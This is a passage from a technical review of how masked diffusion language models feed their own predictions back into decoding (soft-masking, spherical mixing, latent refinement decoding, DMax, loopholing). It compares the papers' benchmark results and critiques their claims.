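| First 80% | 24.8 | 30.9 | 61.6 | 20.2 | 34.4 |
| First 50% | 24.8 | 30.7 | 61.8 | 19.8 | 34.3 |
| First 20% | 24.8 | 30.6 | 59.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Last 80% | 17.4 | 25.2 | 59.3 | 18.2 | 30.0 |

(The paper prints 31.4 as the control's average, but its four scores average 30.7.) Leaving feedback out of the first fifth of the steps eliminates the average gain. On the two code benchmarks, feedback in the first fifth is also sufficient, because adding it later changes almost nothing. The mathematics results are different. With feedback in the first fifth alone, the gain on GSM8K shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.3, so feedback seems to help for longer on those problems, although the scores vary by about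 two points between seeds.

Early steps have the most masks and so the least context. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a masked diffusion model that adds its preliminary predictions back into the input. This feedback helps most when many tokens are masked, and without it, perplexity with half the tokens masked rises from 69.0 to 214.0. The paper attributes the benefit to each position having access to the model's current predictions for its neighbours before any of them has a definite token. That would make words drawn in the same step less likely to clash, and would also explain the larger gains when the sampler takes few steps.

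In these tasks, the prompt already narrows down much of the answer, and the measured entropies were mostly low. The emphasis on early steps can therefore fit with a rule that carries almost nothing from uncertain positions.

Soft-masking adds a modest amount of work to each step. On an A100, a common data-centre graphics processor, the 169M model took 22.26 seconds to generate 1,024 tokens in 1,024 steps with soft masks and 19.78 seconds without, an overhead of 12.5%. About two thirds of the extra time went into computing the soft masks, mostly finding the top three tokens. This computation should take up a smaller share of the total time in a larger model, because each run of the network takes longer.

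In the same measurement, the decoder, which skips the network when its input has not changed, ran it 651 times with soft masks and 636 times without. Both counts are within the range expected by chance, since the schedule alone predicts about 647 steps, give or take 10, in which some token changes. Hersche and colleagues instead attribute the extra runs to soft masks changing more often than plain ones. The soft-masked model apparently also skipped nearly all the steps in which no token changed, rather than using them to refine its predictions, as Jo and colleagues had in mind for a carried state.

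## Spherical soft-masking: does straight-line mixing harm the signal?

A soft mask moves along a straight line from the mask embedding to the average of the most likely tokens as $\lambda$, the weight of the prediction, grows. In August 2026, Nigam and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee argued that embeddings lie on a sphere and that a straight line is the wrong path between them. After a short training run, their curved version generated better text than the original rule, but the experiments don't make clear whether the curve caused the improvement.

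### Mixing along an arc

The argument rests on two measurements of the released MDLM. The embeddings of common and rare tokens have nearly the same length, so they lie close to the surface of a sphere. The angle between the mask embedding and the average of the top predictions stays near 73° throughout training. A straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the interior, so a mixture on that line is shorter than either endpoint. Because the network learned from vectors near the surface, Nigam and colleagues expect these shorter mixtures to carry the prediction less accurately.

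Their replacement has three stages:

1. Scale the top $k$ embeddings to length 1 and find their Fréchet mean, the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to them, weighted by probability. No formula gives this direction exactly, so the procedure starts at the likeliest token and makes three corrections, each time moving along the sphere towards the weighted average of the candidates.
2. Move from the mask's direction $\mathbf{a}$ towards this mean $\mathbf{b}$ along the arc that connects them, covering a fraction $\lambda$ of the angle $\theta$ between the two:

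$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{1}{\sin\theta}\Big[\mathbf{a}\,\sin(\theta-\lambda\theta) + \mathbf{b}\,\sin(\lambda\theta)\Big]$$

3. Multiply $\mathbf{s}$ by the length of the mask embedding.

The result has the mask's length at every $\lambda$. The entropy rule that sets $\lambda$ and the two-pass training stay the same.

Equal lengths are weak evidence that a network needs its inputs on a sphere. Vectors of 768 independent random numbers, the same size as this model's embeddings, also have nearly equal lengths, with a standard deviation under 3% of the mean. It takes an experiment to find out whether the network performs worse when an input leaves the sphere.

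### Results after 7,000 updates

Nigam and colleagues trained the released MDLM for 7,000 more updates with plain masks, straight-line mixing or spherical mixing. Both kinds of soft mask used $k=3$ and appeared in half the updates. Each model generated 1,024-token texts. The figures for 64, 128 and 256 steps are averages over three seeds, and those for 512 steps come from one seed.

| Steps | Generative perplexity, plain | Generative perplexity, straight | Generative perplexity, spherical | MAUVE, plain | MAUVE, straight | MAUVE, spherical |
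|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.25 | 82.58 | 72.50 | 0.0086 | 0.0091 | 0.0117 |
| 128 | 73.15 | 69.07 | 59.76 | 0.0116 | 0.0148 | 0.0189 |
| 256 | 66.18 | 62.46 | 53.73 | 0.0176 | 0.0231 | 0.0354 |
| 512 | 63.43 | 59.46 | 51.01 | 0.0199 | 0.0264 | 0.0412 |

Straight-line mixing lowers generative perplexity by 4 to 5 points and spherical mixing by 12 to 15. With three seeds, the 95% confidence intervals of the three methods do not overlap at any budget. Entropy is about 0.02 lower with spherical mixing than with straight-line mixing (5.566 against 5.584 at 64 steps), so the texts are slightly less varied, but this small drop probably explains little of the perplexity gain.

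The MAUVE scores are harder to interpret. At 256 steps, spherical mixing roughly doubles the plain-mask score, from 0.018 to 0.035, but the scale runs to 1, and at these scores text from all three models is easy to tell from human writing. The confidence intervals for straight-line and spherical mixing also overlap. Spherical mixing probably does score higher, though, because at each budget with three seeds, every spherical run scored higher than every straight-line run.

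### How much a straight line shrinks the vector

If the mask and the average prediction have equal length and lie at an angle $\theta$, straight-line mixing leaves this fraction of the length:

$$\sqrt{1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)(1-\cos\theta)}$$

At 73° and $\lambda=0.5$ the fraction is 80%, a substantial loss. But after 7,000 updates the average $\lambda$ was only 0.030 with straight-line mixing and 0.056 with spherical mixing. The table gives the effect at these values and the angle by which each method turns the vector away from the mask.

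| λ | Length left by a straight line | Turn, straight | Turn, spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 97.9% | 1.7° | 2.2° |
| 0.056 | 96.2% | 3.2° | 4.1° |
| 0.500 | 80.4% | 36.5° | 36.5° |

At its own average $\lambda$, the straight-line model loses about 2% of the length, which seems too little to account for a 10-point gap in generative perplexity. The models differ much more in the amount of feedback, since the straight-line model turns the mask by 1.7° and the spherical model by 4.1°. With a $\lambda$ of 0.030, the spherical model would have turned the mask by only 2.2°, so most of the difference comes from its larger $\lambda$ and little from the path.

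The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that every position has the average $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ depends on how confident the prediction is. An average of 0.03 could mean that 6% of the masks have a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and the rest have a $\lambda$ of zero. Those 6%, which would have the most useful predictions, would lose a fifth of their length. Nigam and colleagues report only the average. The assumption of equal lengths is also slightly wrong, because the ordinary average of several different embeddings is shorter than the embeddings themselves.

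The path matters even less than the table suggests. Rescaling a straight-line mixture to the mask's length puts it on the arc, because every mixture of two vectors lies in the plane they span, and that plane cuts the sphere along the arc. Nigam and colleagues mistakenly write that it would not. *Approximating slerp* (2015), a post on computer animation, explains that the rescaled line follows the same path at an uneven speed, so adjusting the mixing weight gives the same result. At 73° the two methods never differ by more than about 2° for the same $\lambda$, and training can adjust $\lambda$ to compensate.

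The Fréchet mean also seems to add little, because changing the number of corrections from one to five had no consistent effect on perplexity. That leaves the restored length and the larger $\lambda$ as the most likely causes. Rescaling a straight-line mixture to the mask's length would have tested the effect of length, and fixing $\lambda$ would have tested the effect of its larger value. The implementation has a setting that fixes $\lambda$, but the published comparison uses only learned values.

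Nigam and colleagues take the larger $\lambda$ as support for their theory, reasoning that more of the feedback is retained in training when its geometry is right. However, the learned value is unstable. In three spherical runs that differed only in the number of corrections, the average $\lambda$ after 1,181 updates was 0.059, 0.035 and 0.060. That spread is as wide as the final gap between the two methods, although the final values are more reliable because they are averaged over three seeds.

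### Does straight-line feedback degrade training?

The paper also claims that straight-line feedback makes training worse and that spherical feedback avoids this. Training perplexity after 7,000 updates was 24.20 with plain masks, 24.32 with straight-line mixing and 24.24 with spherical mixing. The supposed damage of 0.12 is close to the differences of up to 0.11 that Nigam and colleagues called noise when they varied the number of corrections. Spherical mixing did not beat plain masks either.

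Hersche and colleagues started from the same released model and found the opposite. Over 100,000 updates, straight-line feedback improved held-out perplexity well beyond the plain-mask control, while $\omega_s$, the cap on $\lambda$, rose from near 0 to close to 1. The average $\lambda$ can still be low with a cap near 1, because the entropy rule suppresses feedback at uncertain positions, and most masked words in web text are uncertain. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the feedback helps prediction.

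Training length is the most obvious explanation. Hersche and colleagues trained for fourteen times as many updates, at ten times the learning rate, and used soft masks in 80% of them. A network trained for a million updates on only plain masks needs time to learn to use anything else, and 7,000 small updates may not be enough.

The initial settings also differ. Hersche and colleagues began with almost no feedback and let training add it, whereas Nigam and colleagues began with an average $\lambda$ of about 0.13, which training then reduced. Nigam and colleagues also set the midpoint of the entropy rule at 4.0 instead of 0.75, so their model at first received strong feedback even where it was choosing among dozens of plausible tokens. An early rise in perplexity would be unsurprising with these settings, regardless of the geometry.

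The two groups used different samplers and MAUVE settings, so the fairest comparison is how much each method lowers generative perplexity relative to its own plain-mask control.

| Steps | Straight, 7,000 updates | Spherical, 7,000 updates | Straight, 100,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 5.6% | 18.3% | 15.0% |
| 256 | 5.6% | 18.8% | 21.9% |
| 512 | 6.3% | 19.6% | 26.1% |

With longer training, straight-line mixing overtakes the short spherical run at 256 and 512 steps, so the straight line is unlikely to cause lasting damage. The table also shows that spherical mixing achieved most of the same gain with a small fraction of the training. It may be a faster way to adapt an existing model, but its advantage may shrink or vanish as training continues. Nobody seems to have trained the spherical version for 100,000 updates.

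The timing of the feedback may also have held back the short runs. During generation, Nigam and colleagues apply spherical feedback only between $t=0.8$ and $t=0.2$, and presumably do the same with the straight-line version. The first fifth of the steps therefore uses plain masks. In Hersche and colleagues' tests on Dream-7B, feedback mattered most in this part of decoding.

*Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also warns against simply adding token mixtures to the input. It argues that this disrupts the masking scheme and makes training unstable, because each prediction depends on earlier ones. These objections are unrelated to spherical geometry.

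### Tests on frozen models

No independent replication of the 169M experiment appears to have been published by early October 2026. The closest work is *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026), a September paper from the National University of Singapore that treats Nigam and colleagues' paper as concurrent. It applies soft masks without any training to four larger models, three from the LLaDA family and Dream-7B. Training length therefore can't explain its results, but the networks were also never trained to process mixtures. The method keeps the ordinary average of the top tokens and uses the arc only to mix that average with the mask. It also fixes $\lambda$, usually at 0.3, far above the averages learned in the 169M model.

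Straight-line mixing still usually helped. With four tokens committed per step, Dream-7B solved 17.7% of HumanEval problems with plain masks, 23.8% with straight-line mixing and 32.3% with spherical mixing. Other gains were much smaller, and on MBPP at the same rate, straight-line mixing scored slightly below plain masks for both Dream-7B and the original LLaDA.

Kawamura and colleagues also tested for the clashes that arise when a model fills several masks at once. They wrote 70 prompts with two acceptable answers, such as "New York" and "San Diego", and used reverse KL divergence to measure how much probability each method gave to combinations that are unlikely when the same model fills one mask at a time. Lower values are better. For LLaDA, the divergence fell from 2.20 with plain masks to 0.34 with straight-line mixing and 0.25 with spherical mixing. For Dream-7B, it fell from 4.27 to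 4.11 and 1.76, respectively. Straight-line mixing therefore achieved most of spherical mixing's improvement in LLaDA but almost none of it in Dream-7B.

In these models, unlike in MDLM, the mask embedding and the average prediction are almost at right angles. In LLaDA, a half-and-half straight mix had 86% of the mask's length on average. It also turned 60% of the way from the mask toward the prediction instead of half, because the average prediction is longer than the mask embedding. The same $\lambda$ therefore gives a different amount of feedback on the straight path than on the spherical one.

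Unlike Nigam and colleagues, Kawamura and colleagues tested a straight-line mixture rescaled to the mask's length. It scored 0.6 to 6.1 points below spherical mixing on both MATH-500 and HumanEval in all three models. Giving the spherical mixture the length of the average prediction instead of the mask's also lowered every score, by 0.6 to 4.3 points, which suggests that length itself has some effect when the network cannot adapt.

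The comparison of the two paths is less clear because using the same $\lambda$ for both compares different points on one arc. For LLaDA at $\lambda=0.3$, the measured lengths imply a turn of about 30° for the rescaled line and 27° for spherical mixing. Their HumanEval scores were 42.1% and 45.1%, a difference of five problems out of 164. A fair test would tune $\lambda$ separately for each path.

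## Latent refinement decoding and other soft-token decoders for large models

*Latent Refinement Decoding* (2025), led from King's College London, feeds soft masks to frozen models with seven billion or more parameters. It appeared eleven months before the soft-token decoder by Kawamura and colleagues, who knew of no earlier one that worked without extra training. Three decoders from 2026 use similar feedback but retrain the model for it.

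### Two phases of decoding

Standard decoding commits its first token after a single run of the network over a blank answer. Latent refinement decoding (LRD) first lets the predictions settle. At every open position, it replaces the mask with

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{m}+\alpha\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top-}p}\bar p_v\,\mathbf{e}_v,\qquad \alpha=r_f\left(1-\frac{H}{\log|V|}\right)$$

This is the soft-masking rule with a different weight. As before, $\mathbf{e}_v$ and $\bar p_v$ are the token embeddings and their rescaled probabilities. The sum covers the most likely tokens that together account for 90% of the probability. $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and the cap $r_f$ is fixed at a value between 0.1 and 0.2.

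Unlike the weight in soft-masking, $\alpha$ hardly depends on confidence. Dream's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so $\log|V|$ is 11.9, far above most entropies during decoding. With $r_f=0.1$, $\alpha$ is 0.091 and 0.097 for the two "car" predictions from the soft-masking example, compared with soft-masking weights of 0.11 and 0.76. Even for a position with twenty equally likely tokens, $\alpha$ is 0.075.

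In the first phase, the decoder commits nothing. It runs the network, builds the soft masks, runs the network on them, and repeats. After each run it measures how far the predictions have moved:

$$D_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t^{(i)}\,\|\,p_{t+1}^{(i)}\big)$$

$L$ is the number of positions, and $t$ counts down, so $p_{t+1}$ is the previous prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The phase ends when $D_t$ falls below 0.1, or after 20 runs. With Dream-Instruct, $D_t$ fell below 0.1 within three runs on over 85% of HumanEval problems.

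In the second phase, each step commits the position with the lowest entropy and rebuilds the soft masks at the others. If $D_t$ falls below 0.1 again, the decoder stops and outputs the whole sequence. The first phase ends at the same threshold, so the second continues only if its first commitments cause enough change in the other predictions. The decoder can stop on a wrong answer because the test measures only stability. Because $D_t$ is an average, it can also fall below 0.1 while a few positions in a long window are still changing a lot.

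### Why a frozen model tolerates mixed inputs

A network trained on plain masks has never received a vector between the mask and a token. *Latent Refinement Decoding* attributes the network's tolerance of such vectors to their short length. Dream's mask embedding has a length of 0.334, much less than that of most token embeddings, and a small $r_f$ keeps the mixture short too. The bound on how much an attention layer can amplify a change in its input is tighter for short vectors. The paper offers this only as intuition, since the bound applies to a single layer without residual connections.

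Length is probably not the main reason. Kawamura and colleagues point out that LLaDA and Dream rescale the vector before every sublayer, which makes them less sensitive to its length but preserves its direction. LRD changes that direction little. The lengths that Kawamura and colleagues measured in LLaDA imply that an $\alpha$ of 0.1 turns the mask embedding by about 9° and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 by about 19°, when the average prediction is almost 90° from the mask embedding.

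The content of the mixture matters as well as its closeness to the mask. A control experiment on Dream-Instruct replaced the predicted tokens with random noise of comparable size. At $r_f=0.1$, the noise lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 49.2% on HumanEval and from 80.2% to 70.4% on GSM8K, whereas real predictions raised it to 60.9% and 82.7%. The frozen network can evidently use the token embeddings in the mixture, which is plausible because it processes the same embeddings at every visible position.

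Feeding back too much of the prediction also sharply reduces a frozen model's accuracy. *Latent Refinement Decoding* tested four feedback rules on a frozen LLaDA, including one modelled on soft-masking, and GSM8K accuracy fell to between 0% and 19% at the strongest setting, $r_f=1$. Kawamura and colleagues got their best HumanEval results at $\lambda=0.3$ and suggest that with stronger feedback the network no longer treats the position as unfilled.

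They also tested how a frozen network combines the candidates in a soft mask. On their prompts with two acceptable answers, they ran the model on every combination of masks and candidate tokens that the soft masks could stand for, then averaged the output probabilities and, separately, their logarithms. A network that only preserved uncertainty would match the average of the probabilities. Averaging the logarithms penalises any word that some combinations make very unlikely, even if others favour it. In all four models, the output for real soft masks was closer to the logarithmic average. For LLaDA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, was 0.041 between the output and the logarithmic average, and 0.210 between the output and the average of the probabilities.

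This feedback should make clashes such as "Hong Aviv" rarer, because each position lowers the probability of words that conflict with its neighbours' candidates. Any network whose log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to its input would behave this way, without a special mechanism. The test covered only two to four masks at a time.

### Accuracy without retraining

*Latent Refinement Decoding* tested five models of seven or eight billion parameters on four benchmarks, with output limits of 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 6.3 points across all 60 comparisons. The table shows two of the models at 512 tokens. The baseline commits one token per step.

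| Benchmark | Dream-Instruct-7B, plain | With LRD | Speed-up | LLaDA-Instruct-8B, plain | With LRD | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 56.1 | 60.9 | 2.9× | 43.9 | 48.4 | 1.3× |
| MBPP | 56.7 | 58.8 | 4.6× | 38.2 | 40.6 | 1.5× |
| GSM8K | 80.2 | 82.7 | 3.6× | 81.3 | 84.5 | 2.0× |
| MATH500 | 38.6 | 41.8 | 1.2× | 37.7 | 39.8 | 1.6× |

The tables include no measure of spread. Some scores, such as 36.9% on the 500 problems of MATH500, do not correspond to a whole number of solved problems, so they may be averages of several runs. Dream's gain on HumanEval is about eight problems out of 164, which would be weak evidence alone, but the consistency of the gains across models and benchmarks is more convincing.

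Most of the gain comes from soft masks in the second phase. Without the first phase, Dream-Instruct loses only 0.5 to 1.0 points, and extra refinement before every commitment doesn't help. The stopping rule without soft masks scores within 0.3 points of the baseline. Removing the entropy weighting lowers GSM8K accuracy to 76.8%, below the baseline. The formula makes this weighting matter only where the network is very uncertain, so strong feedback from those positions probably causes the drop. The less likely candidates add little, as in Hersche and colleagues' tests, and accuracy levels off once the mixture covers the top 20% of the probability.

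A more direct test compared soft and plain masks in otherwise identical partial sequences, at positions where Dream-Instruct was about to make a mistake. On problems that LRD went on to solve, soft masks raised the average probability of the correct token from 0.24 to 0.37 on HumanEval and from 0.11 to 0.23 on GSM8K. On problems that LRD also failed, the increases were 0.04 and 0.06, respectively. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because many changes to the input would raise the correct token's probability at a position chosen for a wrong prediction. Running the same test at positions where the model was right would show how often feedback does harm.

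LRD's gains shrink with fewer steps. At 64 and 128 steps, it added 0.4 to 1.8 points for Dream-Base and LLaDA-Instruct. Hersche and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Dream-7B, where trained soft masks helped at small step budgets but reduced code accuracy at the full budget. The difference may arise because LRD adds so little of the prediction at each step that its effect takes many steps to build up.

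### Where the speed-up comes from

Nearly all of LRD's speed-up comes from stopping early. With LRD, Dream-Instruct's HumanEval answers are about 104 tokens long in a 512-token window. Standard decoding uses a step for each of the remaining positions, which mostly hold end-of-text markers. LRD stopped after 153 steps on average, so it took 14.4 seconds per answer instead of 41.8, even though each step took 15% longer.

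LRD's largest speed-up was 10.6×, on MBPP with a window of 1,024 tokens and answers of about 57 tokens. On MATH500, where answers in the same size of window averaged 437 tokens, the speed-up was 1.7×. With early stopping switched off in the second phase, LRD produced 6% to 9% more answer tokens per second than the baseline. This small gain is hard to explain, because a decoder that still commits one token per step and takes longer over each step should be slower.

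LRD also works with decoders that commit several tokens at once. One of these is Fast-dLLM, which reuses computation between steps and commits every token above a confidence threshold. On GSM8K with LLaDA-Instruct, Fast-dLLM alone reached an 11.3× speedup with 78.6% accuracy, and adding LRD raised these to 18.4× and 83.7%.

### DMax: soft tokens that stay open to revision

LRD never revises a committed token. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DMax*, leave the open positions as plain masks and make the chosen tokens soft instead. Their decoder works through blocks of 32 positions. At each step it moves from left to right through the masks and gives each a provisional token, until it reaches one whose prediction falls below a confidence threshold. The next input at a provisional token is

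$$\pi\,\mathbf{e}_y+(1-\pi)\,\mathbf{m}$$

where $y$ is the likeliest token and $\pi$ its probability. The decoder rescales this vector to the weighted average of the two embeddings' lengths. The network predicts these positions again at every step and can still change the token. The decoder commits the block when the top predictions repeat or when every confidence exceeds 0.9.

To teach the model to correct its own mistakes, the training procedure masks 75% of the tokens in a text, fills every mask with a token drawn from the model's own prediction, and trains the model to recover the original from both the masked and the filled version. The model sees only whole tokens and plain masks during training, not the mixtures that two-pass training would supply in the second run. The base model is LLaDA-2.0-mini, and all the training texts are its own answers.

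The table gives GSM8K accuracy at three confidence thresholds. At a threshold of 0, the decoder fills a whole block at once.

| Trained on own guesses | Chosen tokens | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary, fixed | 92.6 | 78.0 | 0.9 |
| No | Soft | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Yes | Ordinary, revisable | 93.0 | 91.3 | 68.2 |
| Yes | Soft | 93.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 |

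At the middle threshold, almost all of the improvement comes from the training, and soft tokens add 0.8 points. Soft tokens add 22 points when the decoder fills the whole block at once, presumably because many guesses are then wrong at the same time and the network needs information about which ones are unreliable. DMax fills 5.48 tokens per run of the network at the middle threshold, while the original model fills 2.04 with 92.6% accuracy at its default threshold of 0.95.

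DMax fails completely without additional training, whereas LRD works on frozen models. DMax's weight $\pi$ is often close to 1, so the network receives something close to an ordinary token and has to predict that position again. Standard training computes no loss at visible tokens, so the network has not learned to make useful predictions there.

### Feedback from uncertain positions and gradual commitment

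*Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* reverses LRD's weighting. It sets the weight to $H/\log|V|$ and mixes in the whole vocabulary. The rationale for this weight is that uncertain positions hold more information for later steps. The table applies the rules to the two "car" predictions and to twenty equally likely tokens, using Dream's vocabulary size, the earlier illustrative soft-masking settings, and $r_f=0.1$ for LRD.

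| Prediction | Soft-masking | LRD | Residual context | DMax, once chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token 0.93, entropy 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.93 |
| Top token 0.50, entropy 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.50 |
| Twenty equal tokens, entropy 3.0 | below 0.000001 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Residual context diffusion needs two stages of training. First, a lightweight reference model learns the task. It is then frozen, and the main model learns to use its predictions as feedback. During generation, the main model uses its own predictions instead, and a temperature setting adjusts their sharpness to match the feedback used in training. The paper reports that about 300 million tokens of training suffice and that accuracy rises by 4 to 11 points. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy nearly doubles, and the model matches the baseline's best score with up to four to five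 times fewer steps.

*Beyond Hard Masks* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns each mask into a token in four stages. A position starts as a mask, becomes a mixture of mask and tokens, then a mixture of tokens alone, and finally a single token. A position becomes a single token only when every position in the block has reached the third stage. The decoder then picks the token with the highest confidence in any prediction since the position entered that stage, so an earlier prediction can be chosen over a less confident recent one. The method also involves training the model, with supervision along the path from mask to token.

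*Latent Refinement Decoding* compared the released weights of both methods with its own decoder on LLaDA-Instruct-8B, at 512 tokens and the full step budget.

| Method | Retrained | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masks | No | 81.3 | 37.7 |
| LRD | No | 84.5 | 39.8 |
| *Beyond Hard Masks* | Yes | 84.0 | 40.0 |
| Residual context | Yes | 79.1 | 37.0 |

Residual context diffusion scores below the unmodified model on both benchmarks. However, a competing group ran the comparison and did not include a model with the same fine-tuning and plain masks, so the training data, rather than the feedback, could have caused the drop. The weights from *Beyond Hard Masks* do about as well as LRD, which uses a frozen model, so training brought no clear advantage on these two tests. DMax gained 0.7 to 3.0 points over its base model on six benchmarks at more cautious settings, but those runs still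 filled three to five tokens per step, well above the one token per step at which Dream-7B lost accuracy with trained soft masks.

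## Loopholing: passing the hidden vector to the next step

A soft mask reduces a prediction to a mixture of token embeddings, and most versions apply it only at positions that are still masked. Jo and colleagues, who named the sampling wall, avoid this reduction with a method called loopholing. It adds the vector from which the network computes its prediction to the next step's input, at both masked and committed positions. The group, based at KAIST in South Korea, EPFL in Switzerland and other institutions, released the paper in October 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026.

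### The update rule

After the last Transformer block, each position holds a hidden vector, which has 768 numbers in the main experiments. An output layer turns it into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens, and these scores become the predicted distribution. Standard decoding then discards the hidden vector. Loopholing passes it on:

$$\mathbf{e}_t = E(z_t)+\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{h}_t),\qquad \mathbf{h}_s=f(\mathbf{e}_t),\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(g(\mathbf{h}_s)\big)$$

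Here $z_t$ is the token or mask at a position, $E(z_t)$ is its embedding, and $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the hidden vector that the previous step produced at that position. The stack of Transformer blocks $f$ processes all positions together and produces the new vectors $\mathbf{h}_s$, and $g$ is the output layer. In the first step, $\mathbf{h}_t$ is zero at every position. Jo and colleagues pass on $\mathbf{h}_s$ instead of the distribution because the vector is much smaller.

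Layer normalisation (LN) rescales the vector to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. In the OpenWebText experiments, all factors and offsets start at zero, so the model begins training as an ordinary MDLM and uses the feedback only to the extent that training changes these values.

Because of the normalisation, loopholing passes on about as strong a signal from a low-confidence position as from a high-confidence one, whereas soft-masking ties the strength of the feedback to confidence.

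*Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?* (2026) points out that Loopholing still draws and commits tokens at random at every step, although the Loopholing paper's subtitle calls the method a "deterministic bypass". The hidden vector is a side channel that complements the sampled tokens. Two words drawn in the same step can therefore still clash.

### A step in which only the vectors change

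Suppose the breakfast example runs with more steps, and the second one is idle. The probabilities are again invented.

| Step | Text going in | Vector added at the second word | Probability of "drank" | Text coming out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ | zero | 0.40 | □ □ □ tea |
| 2 | □ □ □ tea | from step 1 | 0.58 | □ □ □ tea |
| 3 | □ □ □ tea | from step 2 | 0.63 | she □ green tea |

In step 2 the network reads three masks and "tea", each with its own hidden vector from the previous step added. The vector at the second word comes from the prediction in which "drank" and "made" were the leading candidates, and the vector at "tea" comes from a prediction in which "coffee" was almost as likely. The network computes new hidden vectors from these inputs, but the sampler happens to fill no masks in this step.

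A standard MDLM would repeat its predictions in step 3. With loopholing, the text is the same but the added vectors are new, so step 3 continues the computation through another twelve blocks. The later prediction may not be better, because training never rewards the model for improving over many steps.

The sampler also can no longer skip the network on idle steps, because each step now uses the output of the one before. Jo and colleagues report almost no overhead during generation. This is true of each run of the network, but loopholing needs more runs. To generate one text in 1,024 steps, it runs the network 1,024 times, while an MDLM that skips idle steps runs it only about 647 times.

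### Training from a zero vector

During training, Loopholing runs the network twice on the same masked text with probability $p$. The first run starts from a zero vector at every position, and its hidden vectors are passed to the second as $\mathbf{h}_t$. A stop-gradient makes these vectors fixed inputs, so the network learns only from the second run. With probability $1-p$, the network runs once with zero vectors, as it does at the start of every generation.

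Unlike in soft-masking, the second run also receives new inputs at the visible tokens.

Jo and colleagues tested six values of $p$ on the One Billion Word dataset, using sequences of 128 tokens. Perplexity was 27.60 for MDLM, 26.88 with $p=0.1$, 26.39 with $p=0.5$, 25.95 with $p=0.9$ and 26.34 with $p=1$. Feedback in a tenth of the updates gives over 40% of the largest gain. Perplexity is slightly worse at $p=1$ than at $p=0.9$, which agrees with what Hersche and colleagues found for soft masks. The main experiments use $p=0.9$.

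### Results on web text

The main models have 169 million parameters and trained on OpenWebText for a million updates. Loopholing lowered the upper bound on MDLM's perplexity from 23.05 to 21.90. (Jo and colleagues' introduction gives the baseline as 23.82, which is the score of their own uniform-noise model.) Across seven datasets the models had not trained on, perplexity fell on six and rose from 66.73 to 69.53 on the seventh, One Billion Word. As with soft masks, each of these predictions takes two runs of the network.

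Generated text improved far more. Jo and colleagues also applied loopholing to UDLM, a uniform diffusion model, which can revise every token at every step. Each figure below is an average over 512 texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Steps | Masked, standard | Masked, loopholing | Uniform, standard | Uniform, loopholing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 198.72 | 248.02 | 95.90 | 75.55 |
| 64 | 145.48 | 122.34 | 86.24 | 56.27 |
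| 128 | 125.04 | 83.10 | 80.39 | 45.47 |
| 256 | 114.05 | 64.76 | 77.64 | 38.76 |
| 512 | 112.83 | 53.56 | 77.78 | 32.83 |
| 1,024 | 108.94 | 49.13 | 73.95 | 28.76 |
| 2,048 | 107.20 | 44.51 | 75.45 | 25.06 |

At 1,024 steps, loopholing cuts the masked model's generative perplexity by 55%. At 512 steps, its perplexity is still less than half that of MDLM at 1,024, and it runs the network fewer times even if MDLM skips idle steps. The standard models stop improving after a few hundred steps, while both loopholing models keep improving up to the largest number tested.

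At 32 steps the masked model gets worse. A likely cause is the same mismatch between training and generation as in soft-masking. The carried vector comes from a partial sequence with about 32 fewer visible tokens than the current one, and the model can't revise a token it chose using that outdated information. The uniform model can revise its tokens, which may be why it improves even at 32 steps.

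Repetition doesn't explain the masked model's gain. Its entropy at 1,024 steps is 5.545, lower than MDLM's 5.637 but still above the 5.442 of real pages. Self-BLEU, which measures how many phrases the generated texts share with one another, rose from 0.213 to 0.230, still below the 0.250 of real pages.

The result for the uniform model is less clear. Its entropy falls from 5.551 at 32 steps to 5.418 at 1,024 and 5.366 at 2,048, below that of human text. Jo and colleagues note that it beats their autoregressive baseline, 28.76 against 34.40, but the autoregressive texts are more varied, with an entropy of 5.573. Sampling those texts more conservatively would lower both their score and their entropy. Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues (2026) therefore compare models at equal entropy in *Loopholing All the Way*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper. At 64 steps, their new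 method beats loopholing in this comparison but only comes close to the autoregressive model.

The printed samples illustrate these scores. The MDLM sample is a video-game guide that breaks down into strings of invented terms and numbers. A sample from the masked loopholing model stays on topic for longer, but its content is nonsense. It is written as a science news story, with a quoted co-author and a journal reference, about reptiles that laid eggs between constellations.

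On LAMBADA, which asks the model to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 52.4%. On six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, average accuracy stayed at about 37.4%, changing by no more than a tenth of a point. A carried state should help more with tasks like LAMBADA, where the passage contains the answer, than with questions that depend on what the model already knows.

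### Arithmetic puzzles and Sudoku

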